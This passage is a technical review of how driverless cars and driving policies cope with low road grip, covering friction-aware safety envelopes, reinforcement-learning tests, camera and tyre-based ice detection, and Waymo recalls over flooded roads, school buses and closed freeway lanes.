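The fairest comparison is between the fixed envelope and the one that adapts only to friction, because they differ only in the friction value they use. On snow, replacing the assumed friction of 0.8 with the correct 0.2 raised the success rate from 50% to 100%.

The fixed envelope rarely failed by following too closely. Most of its failures on snow were lane departures, because it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed. Yang and colleagues explain that its gap was large enough for the sudden stop in these scenarios. If the simulated snow also limited how hard the car in front could brake, the calculation above may explain why a gap chosen for dry roads could be enough. The experiment is therefore better evidence that knowing the grip helps a car stay on the road than that it prevents rear-end crashes.

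A second experiment, with no car in front, supports this reading. On snow, the controller without an envelope and the one with a fixed envelope each completed 6 of 18 runs, all at the lowest speed on each map. VLM-CASE completed all 18 by slowing down for the bends, at an average speed of 44 km/h. At its closest point in each run, though, the car was on average only 18 cm from the edge of its lane.

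The controller without a grip model also used a vision-language model. In Long and colleagues' design, that model sets the desired speed, the following distance and the weight of each driving goal. On snow, the controller stayed well back from the car in front, but all nine of its failures were lane departures. A model that recognizes snow may therefore be of limited use if the controller has no physical limit to adjust. However, the original design did not steer, so Yang and colleagues had to add a basic steering controller. A better one might have prevented some of the departures.

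With the envelope that adapted only to friction, the car also kept a longer time to collision on snow than on the dry road when the car ahead braked. Time to collision is how long two cars would take to collide if both kept their current speeds. Its lowest value in each run averaged 3.6 seconds on snow and 2.7 seconds on the dry road.

Some of the other conclusions rest on very few runs. Yang and colleagues argue that a car needs to adapt to visibility as well as friction, because a larger gap allows gentler braking and leaves more grip for steering. This is plausible, but on the wet road the success rates of 94.4% and 100% differ by only one run out of 18. Eighteen successes on snow do not establish a low failure rate either, because even with a true failure rate of 15%, 18 independent runs would all succeed about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker still because three repeats of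 the same scenario are not fully independent.

### Ice with a dry label

VLM-CASE's vision-language model labelled the road surface correctly in 84.5% of 1,056 test images. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 8,448 images from CARLA, it labelled 99.4% correctly.

However, the test images came from the same simulator. CARLA has no snow-covered roads, so Yang and colleagues laid a snow texture over the road and reduced the tyres' grip accordingly. They also calibrated the table of friction values in CARLA. The model therefore only had to recognise a texture it had seen in training, and the table then supplied the matching grip. The driving tests are good evidence that knowing the grip helps, but weak evidence that a vision-language model can identify it on a real road.

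Clear ice would be much harder to identify. The model's instructions define snow as visible snow or slush and include no label for ice. The model has to choose one of the three surfaces, with no "uncertain" option, so it would probably label clear ice as dry or wet.

The next table applies the gap formula at 50 km/h to a road with a true friction coefficient of 0.1. The car keeps the gap its label requires, the car in front brakes at 7.85 m/s², and the other assumptions are unchanged.

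| Surface label | Assumed μ | Gap | Gap in seconds | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 14 m | 1.0 | 47 km/h |
| Wet | 0.4 | 26 m | 1.9 | 43 km/h |
| Snow | 0.2 | 51 m | 3.7 | 35 km/h |
| Ice (not available in VLM-CASE) | 0.1 | 100 m | 7.2 | no collision |

With the dry label, the car hits the one in front at almost its original speed. Even the snow label would not prevent the crash. With the dry label, the friction circle would also allow the car to enter the bend of radius 100 m at 50 km/h, but on this ice no car could take it faster than about 36 km/h. The controller could therefore obey every limit in its envelope and still slide off the road.

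The runs with the fixed envelope involved a milder version of the same mistake. They overstated the grip on snow fourfold, and half of them failed. Labelling ice as dry would overstate the grip eightfold.

Adding a label for ice would help only if the image contained enough evidence to choose it. In the earlier invented example, cold air and a car ahead that brakes without slowing much raised the probability of ice from 1% to 74%. VLM-CASE uses neither cue to estimate grip. It has no temperature reading, and its model classifies the surface from the appearance of the pavement in one image at a time. The motion of the car ahead affects the required gap, so the system can respond correctly to braking on a visibly slippery road, but it can't infer from the braking that the road is slippery.

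VLM-CASE has an explicit friction coefficient, so a weather service or a wheel-slip measurement could lower it without retraining. It is harder to decide how low to set the coefficient when the evidence is uncertain. If the system assumed ice whenever there was a 10% chance of it, the car would keep a gap of 100 m at 50 km/h, and other drivers would keep pulling into it. If the car and the one ahead both slowed to 30 km/h, the gap would fall to 39 m, which is more practical but still long for a city street.

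The simulations also didn't test sudden changes of surface, since each scenario had one surface throughout. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 m between two images and another 16 m while the model processes the second. The camera faces forward, so this delay may not matter when the change is visible. But on a bridge with clear ice, the car might reach the ice before the system had any sign of it.

### Learning to drive on wet roads

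A driving system could learn to handle low grip through practice instead of calculating how to respond. In *SceneFactory*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two driving policies in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes to make the actions that led to them more likely. The roads came from Waymo recordings, and up to 16 cars shared each scene.

The first policy trained in simulated worlds, 10% of which had wet roads, and its input included the surface type and water depth. The second policy trained only on dry roads, and its input always indicated a dry surface. Zhu and colleagues tested both on 64 new road layouts with 624 cars in total.

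They measured how hard a car would have to brake to avoid hitting another. For a closing speed v and a gap d, the required deceleration is v²/(2d). They averaged each car's highest value over all the cars.

| Road | Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Mean peak required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (μ = 1.1) | Told the surface | 77.2% | 5.1% | 37.1 m/s² |
| Dry (μ = 1.1) | Trained only on dry roads | 77.9% | 6.3% | 50.2 m/s² |
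| Wet (μ = 0.86) | Told the surface | 77.9% | 5.9% | 27.8 m/s² |
| Wet (μ = 0.86) | Trained only on dry roads | 78.0% | 6.3% | 58.7 m/s² |
| Deep water (μ ≈ 0.001) | Told the surface | 8.2% | 0.6% | 0.93 m/s² |
| Deep water (μ ≈ 0.001) | Trained only on dry roads | 8.0% | 1.0% | 0.99 m/s² |

Zhu and colleagues call the nearly equal success rates a negative result for navigation. They interpret the first policy's lower required deceleration on the wet road as a sign that it had learned to brake more gently. Required deceleration fell from the dry road to the wet road for the first policy and rose for the second, which supports their interpretation. But the first policy's required deceleration was already 13.1 m/s² lower than the second's on the dry road. The difference grew to 30.9 m/s² on the wet road, so only 17.8 m/s² of it is specific to the wet surface.

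The cars cannot actually have braked this hard, because a friction coefficient of 0.86 limits braking to about 8.4 m/s². The first policy's average is more than three times that limit, and the second's is seven times. Yet only about 6% of the cars collided. Other cars may have moved out of the way, or a few extreme values may have raised the averages.

For example, a car that closes in at 1 m/s on another car 1 mm away has a required deceleration of 500 m/s². If 6% of the cars had peaks like this, they would add 30 m/s² to the average, which is about the difference between the two policies on the wet road. Such gaps are likely in this test because collisions did not end the runs. The median would have been more informative, as would the share of cars that needed more braking than the road allowed.

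The wet road was not very slippery. Its friction coefficient of 0.86 is higher than the 0.8 that VLM-CASE uses for dry asphalt. The only more slippery surface in the test was deep water, where the cars had almost no grip and both policies failed. The test included no surface with friction similar to that of snow or ordinary ice.

The comparison also cannot show what caused the difference, because the policies differed in both their training roads and the information they received about the surface. The simulator supplied that information directly, so neither policy had to recognise a wet road. One appendix suggests that wet training worlds differed from dry ones only in the policy's input, while another describes a separate wheel friction coefficient for each world. The collapse in deep water shows that grip changed in the tests, but it is unclear whether it changed in training. Zhu and colleagues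 also compared only one training run of each kind, and two runs of the same method can produce policies that drive quite differently.

### Information about grip that a policy hardly uses

*SceneFactory-3D* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a successor from largely the same group, shows how much training runs can differ. The team simulated a straight two-lane road on which one lane closed and five of the 12 cars had to merge. They copied each scene and changed only the grip in the closing lane, the slope of the road, or both, which gave 21 conditions with the same cars in the same starting positions.

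The experiment used three kinds of policy, each trained four times. The first kind was trained only on ordinary roads. The second started from the first and was trained further on roads with varied friction and slopes. The third had the same additional training, but also received the exact friction and slope at six points up to 40 m ahead. Each trained policy then drove in 1,024 versions of the scene. A car succeeded if it got past the closure without colliding, leaving the road or entering the closed part of the lane.

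| Policy | Success with full grip | Average loss at μ = 0.35 | Average loss at μ = 0.18 | Smallest and largest loss at μ = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads only | 81% | 27 points | 57 points | 21 to 90 points |
| Varied roads | 87% | 12 points | 49 points | 7 to 83 points |
| Varied roads, with grip and slope ahead as input | 86% | 5 points | 26 points | 6 to 47 points |

On average, the policies with information about the road ahead lost the least, but results varied so much between training runs that four runs per method were too few to establish a difference. Zhu and colleagues point out that testing one policy per method could have produced any ranking. The same problem applies to the comparison of two policies in the earlier *SceneFactory* test.

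Fewer cars probably had trouble themselves than the losses suggest. When a car overturned, the simulator restarted the whole scene, and every car that had not yet passed the closure counted as a failure. Most of the losses in the open lane, which kept its full grip, came from these restarts. The simulator's tyre model also omits anti-lock brakes, and Zhu and colleagues have not calibrated it against real vehicles.

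Driving more slowly may protect a car even if its planner has no information about grip. With full grip, a version of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed got every car past the closure, and it lost 19 points at μ = 0.18. It averaged about 11 m/s, compared with 15 to 16 m/s for the learned policies, but it ran on only 32 of the scenes, so the comparison is rough. Slower learned policies also tended to lose less than faster ones, with some exceptions.

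The most important result is that none of the policies slowed down appreciably before the slippery stretch, even those that received the exact friction ahead. At 20 m before it, their speeds were between 0.2 m/s lower and 1.3 m/s higher than at the same point in the scene with full grip. They had enough distance to slow down, since a car travelling at 16 m/s can stop within 32 m if it brakes at 4 m/s².

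The same policies entered a steep descent 1.0 to 2.4 m/s slower than a level road, but they had not learned to anticipate low friction, which reduces braking much more. An 8% descent reduces the car's hardest braking by only about 8%, while a friction coefficient of 0.25 reduces it by about 74%.

In separate tests, Zhu and colleagues changed the friction information but not the road itself. The policies drove about as safely when given a false μ of 0.3 everywhere as when given the true values. All of these scenes contained slippery patches, so the false value was at least partly right. But the result suggests that the policies benefited mostly from being more cautious in general, rather than from information about exactly where grip was low.

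The result is relevant to the earlier argument that a model will use information about the surface only if training rewards it for doing so. The policies had perfect information about the surface and had been trained on slippery roads. The reward favoured progress and penalised collisions and leaving the route. But the slippery patches in training were only 25 to 70 m long, so perhaps cars often crossed them at full speed without a penalty.

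VLM-CASE uses the friction coefficient to limit which actions the controller may take, so the controller does not have to learn to slow down. The same limits could in principle constrain a learned planner. Yang and colleagues expect them to work with almost any controller, but have tested them only with their own.

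## Measuring grip on real roads

In the simulated tests, each surface had a known grip, which a system either received directly or looked up from the road's appearance. A real car has to estimate the grip itself, early enough to act on it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on dry asphalt towards a bridge covered in clear ice, and 30 km/h is a safe speed on the bridge. Slowing down at 2 m/s² takes 31 m, and one second of reaction time adds 14 m, so the car needs warning of the ice at least 45 m before reaching it. A camera can view the road at that distance. The car's wheels provide no evidence of the ice until they are on it. If vehicles ahead have already crossed the bridge, their braking or shared data could provide a warning in time. A weather forecast is available hours earlier but covers a whole district rather than one bridge.

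### What cameras can see

Cameras can tell road surfaces apart when they look different. Demetgul and Lazarova Molnar (2025), in *Fuzzy-Logic and Deep Learning for Environmental Condition-Aware Road Surface Classification*, trained networks on 4,000 images from drives around a university campus in Karlsruhe. The best network classified surfaces as asphalt, damaged asphalt, gravel, damaged gravel or paving with about 96% accuracy. There was no class for ice. The drives also covered the same few roads several times, so the test images may have closely resembled the training images.

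Demetgul and Lazarova Molnar propose switching from cameras to a phone's accelerometer in darkness, fog, rain and snow, where cameras do badly. In their tests, the accelerometer did about as well as the camera. However, they drove at 10 km/h on gravel, 30 km/h on paving and 50 km/h on asphalt, so the network may have learned to recognise the speed instead of the surface. Smooth ice would also probably change the vibration very little.

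Clear ice is difficult for a camera to distinguish from a wet road. Snow looks white because its small crystals, with air between them, scatter light in all directions. Clear ice contains few air bubbles, so most of the light passes through it and the camera sees the dark asphalt underneath. The surface of the ice reflects nearly the same amount of light as a film of water (about 1.8% from directly above, compared with 2.0% for water). A camera 1.5 m above the ground views a spot 45 m ahead at an angle of only 2°, and at that angle a smooth film of either one mostly reflects whatever is beyond it. Near-infrared sensors can separate ice from water better because the two absorb that light differently, but these sensors usually measure the road close to the car.

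Weather data can supply some of the information that camera images lack. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (Sutter, Sulia and colleagues, 2025) used 21,653 hand-labelled images from 45 of the New York State transport department's roughly 2,400 roadside cameras. One model classified the images, and a second combined its output with forecasts of temperature, humidity, wind, cloud, snow and precipitation. Accuracy on cameras not used in training was 68.1% with images alone, 80.2% with forecasts added, and 81.5% when several models were also combined.

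| Label given by people | Full system correct | Images alone correct | Often mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90.1% | 65.8% | Wet |
| Wet | 75.9% | 70.6% | Dry or snow |
| Snow | 77.1% | 59.8% | Wet or severe snow |
| Severe snow | 81.5% | 77.2% | Snow |
| Poor visibility | 76.8% | 75.0% | Dry, wet or severe snow |

The most important figure for a warning system is how often it reports an icy road as safe, which an overall accuracy of 81.5% does not show. Calling a snowy road "wet" is more dangerous than erring on the side of caution by calling it "severe snow", but both errors count equally against the 77.1% for snow.

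The labels include no class for ice. The people who labelled the images had weather-station readings, but they could not see clear ice any better than the camera could. They might have labelled an icy road "wet", and if the system did too, the test would have counted a dangerous error as correct. The forecasts also use a 3 km grid, which is too coarse to distinguish a frozen bridge from the road on either side.

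### Why a rolling tyre reveals so little

A tyre can speed a car up or slow it down only if the wheel turns slightly faster or slower than the car is moving. Engineers call the relative difference slip. For a wheel of radius R that turns at a rate ω while the car moves at speed v, the slip is

κ = (Rω − v)/v

In gentle driving, the force increases in proportion to the slip, and the ratio between them depends mostly on the stiffness of the tyre. Grip starts to matter when part of the rubber in contact with the road begins to slide. A simple tyre model, which treats the tread as a row of flexible bristles, gives the amount of slip needed for a deceleration a:

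|κ| = (3μ/c) · [1 − (1 − a/(μg))^(1/3)]

Here c is the tyre's stiffness relative to the load it carries. The next table uses c = 20 as an illustrative value and compares dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) with ice (μ = 0.1) at 50 km/h.

| Deceleration | Share of the ice's grip in use | Slip on dry asphalt | Slip on ice | Difference in wheel speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s² | 10% | 0.051% | 0.053% | 0.2 mm/s |
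| 0.5 m/s² | 51% | 0.26% | 0.32% | 8 mm/s |
| 0.9 m/s² | 92% | 0.48% | 0.85% | 51 mm/s |

Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, adds random errors of about 16 mm/s, measured at the edge of the tyre, to simulated wheel sensor readings. At the lightest braking in the table, this noise is about 70 times the difference in wheel speed between ice and dry asphalt. The difference clearly exceeds the noise only when the car is using nearly all its available grip.

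Averaging many readings reduces random noise but does not remove persistent errors. For example, if wear or low pressure changes the tyre's radius by 0.3 mm, the wheel speed changes by about 14 mm/s for as long as the tyre is in that state.

### Detecting snow and ice while cruising

Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, tested whether machine learning could find other signs of a slippery road in ordinary signals. They used about 20 hours of driving on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice, mostly mild driving on public roads, in an electric car with winter tyres. An optical sensor supplied the labels. They left out wet roads, partly because they could not measure the depth of the water.

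One model, a set of decision trees, used four features of each four-second window, such as how quickly the slip changed. It worked only when the car was driving almost straight at a nearly constant speed. The other, a neural network, used two seconds of wheel speeds, torques, accelerations and steering, and covered a wider range of driving. The tree model classified 8% of the snow and ice windows as having good grip and about 2% of the dry or damp windows as slippery. For the network, these figures were 11% and about 1%.

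Overall accuracy can hide these misses. If 1% of driving took place on snow or ice, the tree model would be correct 97.9% of the time, and about two thirds of its warnings would be false. A system that always reported good grip would be correct 99% of the time but would miss every slippery road.

The 8% combines snow and ice, so the dangerous error for ice alone could be much higher or lower. For example, if ice made up 8% of the slippery windows, the model could have missed all the ice and recognised all the snow, and the combined error would still be 8%.

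The real error rates are probably also higher than the reported ones because the training and test windows overlapped. Each four-second window started 0.1 seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring windows shared 97.5% of their data. If Hariharan and colleagues assigned 70% of the windows to training at random, about 91% of the test windows had at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

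In the New York data, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 86.8% when Sutter and colleagues let images from the same cameras appear in both training and validation. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also tried their models on separate drives. The models recognised snow and rarely reported it on dry roads, although the neural network sometimes did so when the car was braking or accelerating. These results were only qualitative.

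The system also smooths its results over about three seconds so that they don't switch back and forth. At 50 km/h the car travels 42 m in that time, so it could cross a short icy bridge before the warning appeared. These signals, like CADD's slip check, are better suited to recognising that a whole road is snowy and to warning other cars than to protecting the first car to reach a patch of ice.

### Friction maps and shared alerts

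A car can use friction measurements from cars that drove the same road earlier. Ojala's method, FrictionMap, processes a recorded drive, so it can use data from both before and after each moment. It first estimates the car's motion and the forces on its tyres. It then keeps only the moments when slip exceeded 15%, because the tyre was probably at its limit. For those moments, it estimates μ by dividing the horizontal force on the tyre by the load on it. A statistical model fills in the values between those moments and gives an uncertainty range.

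In the only test so far, a simulated drive over patches with different grip, the average error in μ was 0.050, compared with 0.103 for the best of eight methods that estimate grip during the drive. However, Ojala designed the route with sharp braking, acceleration and steering so that the tyres would often reach their limit, and expects worse results in natural driving. A slip of 15% is about 300 times the slip in the first row of the table above, so most ordinary trips would contribute few measurements, and the map's values between them would be guesses.

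An average error of 0.05 is also more serious on ice than on dry asphalt. If the true value is 0.1 and the map gives 0.15, the calculated braking distance from 50 km/h is 66 m instead of 98 m. Such overestimates count the same in the average as harmless underestimates.

Some cars already send friction estimates to a slippery-road alert system, where a central server combines them and warns other cars nearby. Axenhamn and Greppe (2023), in *Autoencoder and Active Learning to Reduce False Positive Warnings*, studied false alerts in such a system, using data from Volvo cars in Gothenburg. Over one year, 56% of the alerts came in spring, 34% in winter, 7% in autumn and 3% in summer. Daily alerts peaked at about 130,000 on 7 March 2023, during a period of freezing weather with precipitation. Several freezing days in January without precipitation produced few alerts or none, so cold air alone would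 have been a poor predictor of alerts.

Many of the summer alerts came from places near speed bumps. Axenhamn and Greppe suspect that driving over the bumps, or braking hard before them, disturbed the friction estimates. Braking may therefore cause false alerts, though it may also be a sign of ice.

The researchers tried to filter out false alerts with an autoencoder. It reconstructed short sequences of friction estimates, and a sequence counted as false if the reconstruction was poor. The best version removed 43% of the sequences that the researchers assumed to be false and kept 90% of those they assumed to be true. They based these assumptions on the weather, the type of road and the locations of speed bumps, and nobody had checked the actual roads. The percentages therefore measure agreement with the assumptions, not with the real grip.

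Even if the percentages were exact, the filter's value would depend on the season. If 950 of 1,000 winter sequences are true, the filter would remove 95 true ones and about 22 false ones. If only 50 of 1,000 summer sequences are true, it would remove 5 true ones and about 408 false ones. The filter could therefore improve the alerts in summer but make them more dangerous in winter, so it should also take the weather into account.

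### Braking by other drivers

Drivers often react to a slippery road before their tyres reach the limit of their grip. In 2018, researchers in Indiana recorded the brake pressure in an Audi on an 11.3 km loop near West Lafayette. They drove the loop on an icy day in February, on a day in March when the road turned from dry to snowy, and on two dry days in July. On the winter days, a second car with an optical sensor followed the Audi to estimate the road's friction.

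The driver pressed the brake more gently on the icy day than in July. In one speed range, the median pressure was about 60% lower. On the March day, the rate at which the driver changed the pressure became much more variable while the measured friction was still 0.82, the same as on the dry road. The researchers concluded that the driver had anticipated the slippery road at least 15 minutes before it became slippery. Anti-lock braking and traction control rarely intervened, even where friction was very low, so a system that relied on them would have missed most of the warning signs.

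The rate of change in brake pressure seems to indicate a change in conditions better than it indicates low grip. On the icy day, when the driver knew from the start that the road was slippery, this rate hardly varied between places where the sensor reported a friction of 0.82 and places where it reported 0.11. The evidence also comes from only one car and two drivers. The dry and icy days differed significantly in statistical tests, but the thousands of readings came from only a few drives, and the traffic may have differed too.

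The study supports using drivers' behaviour as evidence of grip, but it measured how hard and how quickly they pressed the brake pedal, not how often they braked. A car behind cannot observe the pressure on the pedal, because the brake lights look the same whether the driver presses lightly or hard. It would have to receive the data over a network, or measure how much the car ahead slows while its brake lights are on.

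That measurement can also rule out ice. If the car ahead slows at 3 m/s² on a level road, the coefficient of friction between its tyres and that stretch of road must be at least 0.31. Gentle braking is only weak evidence of ice, because the driver may not want to slow down much.

Waymo's patent *Detecting General Road Weather Conditions* (Silver, Gutmann and James, 2020) describes a driverless car that infers a puddle, an ice patch or accumulated snow from a driving action by another vehicle. The wording is broad enough for that action to include repeated braking. The car could also combine what other vehicles did on a stretch of road with the temperature, weather reports and maps to predict whether it would slip there. It could then share the prediction with the rest of the fleet.

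The patent also describes tests with the car's brakes. If the road is straight and no vehicle is close behind, the car could brake briefly until the wheels begin to lose traction. It could also use an ordinary stop, such as one at a red light, and compare its actual position with the expected one. A difference of 50 cm along the road could count as a sign of lost traction. Silver and colleagues give rough figures for expected deceleration: 8 m/s² on a dry road, 5 on a wet one, 2 to 3 on snow and 0.5 on ice.

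Suppose the car plans to slow down at 1 m/s² from 50 km/h but can manage only 0.5 m/s² on ice. After braking for 1.4 seconds and about 19 m, it will be 50 cm further ahead than expected. On snow, the car could brake this gently as planned, so the test would not reveal that the road was slippery. A brake test on the dry road before a bridge would not reveal ice on the bridge either, so the car would still need evidence from vehicles ahead. The patent shows that Waymo's engineers had considered these ideas by December 2018, when the company applied for it. It does not show that Waymo's cars use them or how well they would work.

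### From a weather forecast to a probability of ice

The following calculation uses invented figures to combine a forecast with the behaviour of two cars ahead. After overnight rain and frost, the forecast gives a 20% chance of ice on a stretch of road. A car brakes repeatedly on 40% of icy stretches and on 10% of other stretches.

The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability of ice divided by the probability of no ice. The starting odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The first car brakes repeatedly, which is four times as likely with ice as without it, so the odds rise to 1 and the probability to 50%. If the second car's braking were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 4 and the probability to 80%.

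However, the second driver may be braking only because the first one did. Suppose that, once the first car has braked repeatedly, the second does the same 70% of the time on ice and 50% of the time on other surfaces. The odds are then

(0.20/0.80) × (0.40/0.10) × (0.70/0.50) = 1.4

which gives a probability of 1.4/2.4, or 58%. The second car adds only 8 percentage points, compared with 30 if the cars were independent. A system that treated a line of ten braking cars as ten independent warnings would become almost certain of ice in every traffic jam.

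| Forecast | Ice before any braking | After one car | After two cars, second follows first | After two independent cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost after rain | 20% | 50% | 58% | 80% |
| Cold and dry | 1% | 4% | 5% | 14% |
| Mild | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.2% |

The same braking therefore means very different things in different weather. At 58%, slowing down is justified, and an adaptive safety envelope could use a lower friction coefficient. On a mild day, the braking almost certainly has another cause, and the car can respond as it would in ordinary traffic.

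The result depends heavily on how often drivers brake repeatedly on ice, which none of these road studies measured. If caution leads drivers to brake repeatedly on only 5% of icy stretches, compared with 10% of others, the first car's braking would lower the probability of ice from 20% to 11%. This possibility is worth taking seriously, given the gentler braking in Indiana. A fleet with forward cameras and optical friction sensors could settle the question by recording how often the cars ahead brake on each surface and how much they slow down when they do.

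## Incidents and recalls of driverless cars

Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and some of their mistakes have led to recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and describe the events that revealed it. For driverless cars, the remedy is usually new software or a limit on where and when the car may operate.

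Most of the cases below involve Waymo. In each, the setting changed the meaning of something familiar. None happened on ice or snow, so they are evidence about context-dependent hazards in general, not about winter grip.

### Water of unknown depth

A driverless car has to drive through some water to be useful in the rain. The danger depends on the water's depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car slowed down when it detected water that might be impassable, but it kept going, and the water turned out to be impassable.

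Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, including its fifth and sixth generations. It said the defect was that, on faster roads, the vehicles tended to slow but not stop after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross.

Slowing down is a sensible response to shallow water, because it gives the tyres time to push the water aside. It does much less in deep water, which lifts the car. If h is the height of the water above the car's underside, A the area of the underside, m the car's mass and ρ the density of water, the hardest possible braking is roughly

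a = μg(1 − ρAh/m)

The table uses a car of 2,200 kg with a watertight underside of 8 m², and a friction coefficient of 0.4.

| Water above the underside | Weight left on the tyres | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.9 m/s² |
| 7 cm | 75% | 2.9 m/s² |
| 14 cm | 49% | 1.9 m/s² |
| 21 cm | 24% | 0.9 m/s² |
| 28 cm | none (the car floats) | none |

In this example, 14 cm of water reduces the grip to about that of snow, and another 7 cm reduces it to about that of ice. The formula does not include the car's speed, so a car that enters at walking pace loses just as much grip. Flowing water can also push the car sideways.

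Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in its report. The software may have favoured slowing down over stopping on fast roads because stopping there risks a collision from behind. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the defect is limited to those roads.

The flooded-road case resembles the tests in which Alpamayo-1.5 detected an obstacle and braked too little, except that the car's estimate of the water's depth may have been uncertain. Even a small chance of impassable water is enough reason to turn round, since a detour delays an empty taxi by only a few minutes.

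Waymo restricted its operations on the day of the incident, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Transport Topics reports that Waymo also suspended its service in San Antonio, then resumed driving there, at first without customers.

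These limits did not end the problem. About a month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, which SFist (2026) attributes to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas. The interim remedy applied to faster roads, so it may not have covered the streets where cars drove into flooded areas. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed its recall report on 6 May, and it is unclear whether the company has since finished.

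### Stopped school buses

A car holding up a bus should usually get out of its way. But if the bus is a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, the car should stay where it is, because children may be crossing.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a school bus that was letting students off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

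Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the behaviour to two parts of the software. One keeps cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The other predicts what other road users will do. The first had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed the second. With the new predictions, a car already waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the path.

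The feature that makes way for buses and the new predictions could each have passed a separate test. Making way for a bus is good driving, and the new predictions may have been better on average. The failure occurred only when a particular prediction triggered the feature beside a bus that was loading or unloading, so a developer would have had to test the two together to find it.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while they were investigating why more cars were passing school buses. The company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. In the new software, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

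The Austin school district had counted more incidents, 19 since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT he believed the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

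#### After the update

The incidents continued, and the district had counted 23 by late January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Blad also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. The new predictions could not have caused any that occurred before 20 August.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, in clear weather on a dry road in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while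 its stop arms were still out.

The November update could not have prevented this, because the wrong information came from a person. The simulated safety envelope had the same weakness, since it protected the car only if the road surface was labeled correctly. A remote assistant can supply missing context, but the car needs protection against wrong answers. For example, the software could require a second person to confirm any answer that contradicts what the cameras detect.

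Human drivers did no better that morning. They drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. Three passed after the Waymo had stopped, another passed before the assistant replied, and one followed the Waymo past the bus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) to examine whether Waymo's update was an adequate remedy and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo finished updating its cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

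This does not prove that the update had no effect, because the period after it was much longer. The affected software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between then and the query. If 40 of 100 incidents had happened in the first period and 60 in the second, most would have come after the update, but the rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7 a week.

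If all 60 incidents in the second period happened by the end of March, they fell within about 15 school weeks. The rate would then have been 4.0 a week until the end of March, hardly lower than before, and zero afterwards. In that case, whatever solved the problem probably came after the November update.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to the blog Bot Mutiny in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A proper comparison would also need the number of cars in service in each period. The query does show a serious problem, which is that incidents continued after Waymo had installed the remedy in every affected car.

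#### Why the vehicle counts differ

The vehicle counts in these documents are the number of cars that each recall or investigation covers, not the number of incidents.

| Document | Vehicles | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus investigation, October 2025 | 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate for the fifth generation |
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation cars with the affected software |
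| Flood recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation driverless cars |
| Freeway recall, July 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars covered by the new query |

Waymo reports the defect in 100% of the recalled cars in each of its three reports, because the cars run the same software. The totals probably rose between the end of 2025 and mid-2026 because the fleet was growing. The new query covers 172 fewer cars than the recall it examines. Reuters gives no reason for the difference, but some of the original cars may have left service.

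The incident counts differ for other reasons. Waymo's 12 are citations that it linked to one software fault. The district's 19 and 23 are violations involving its own buses, whatever the cause, counted up to different dates.

### Closed freeway lanes

An empty freeway lane is usually a good way around an obstruction, but if the lane is coned off, people may be working in it.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to the cars wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

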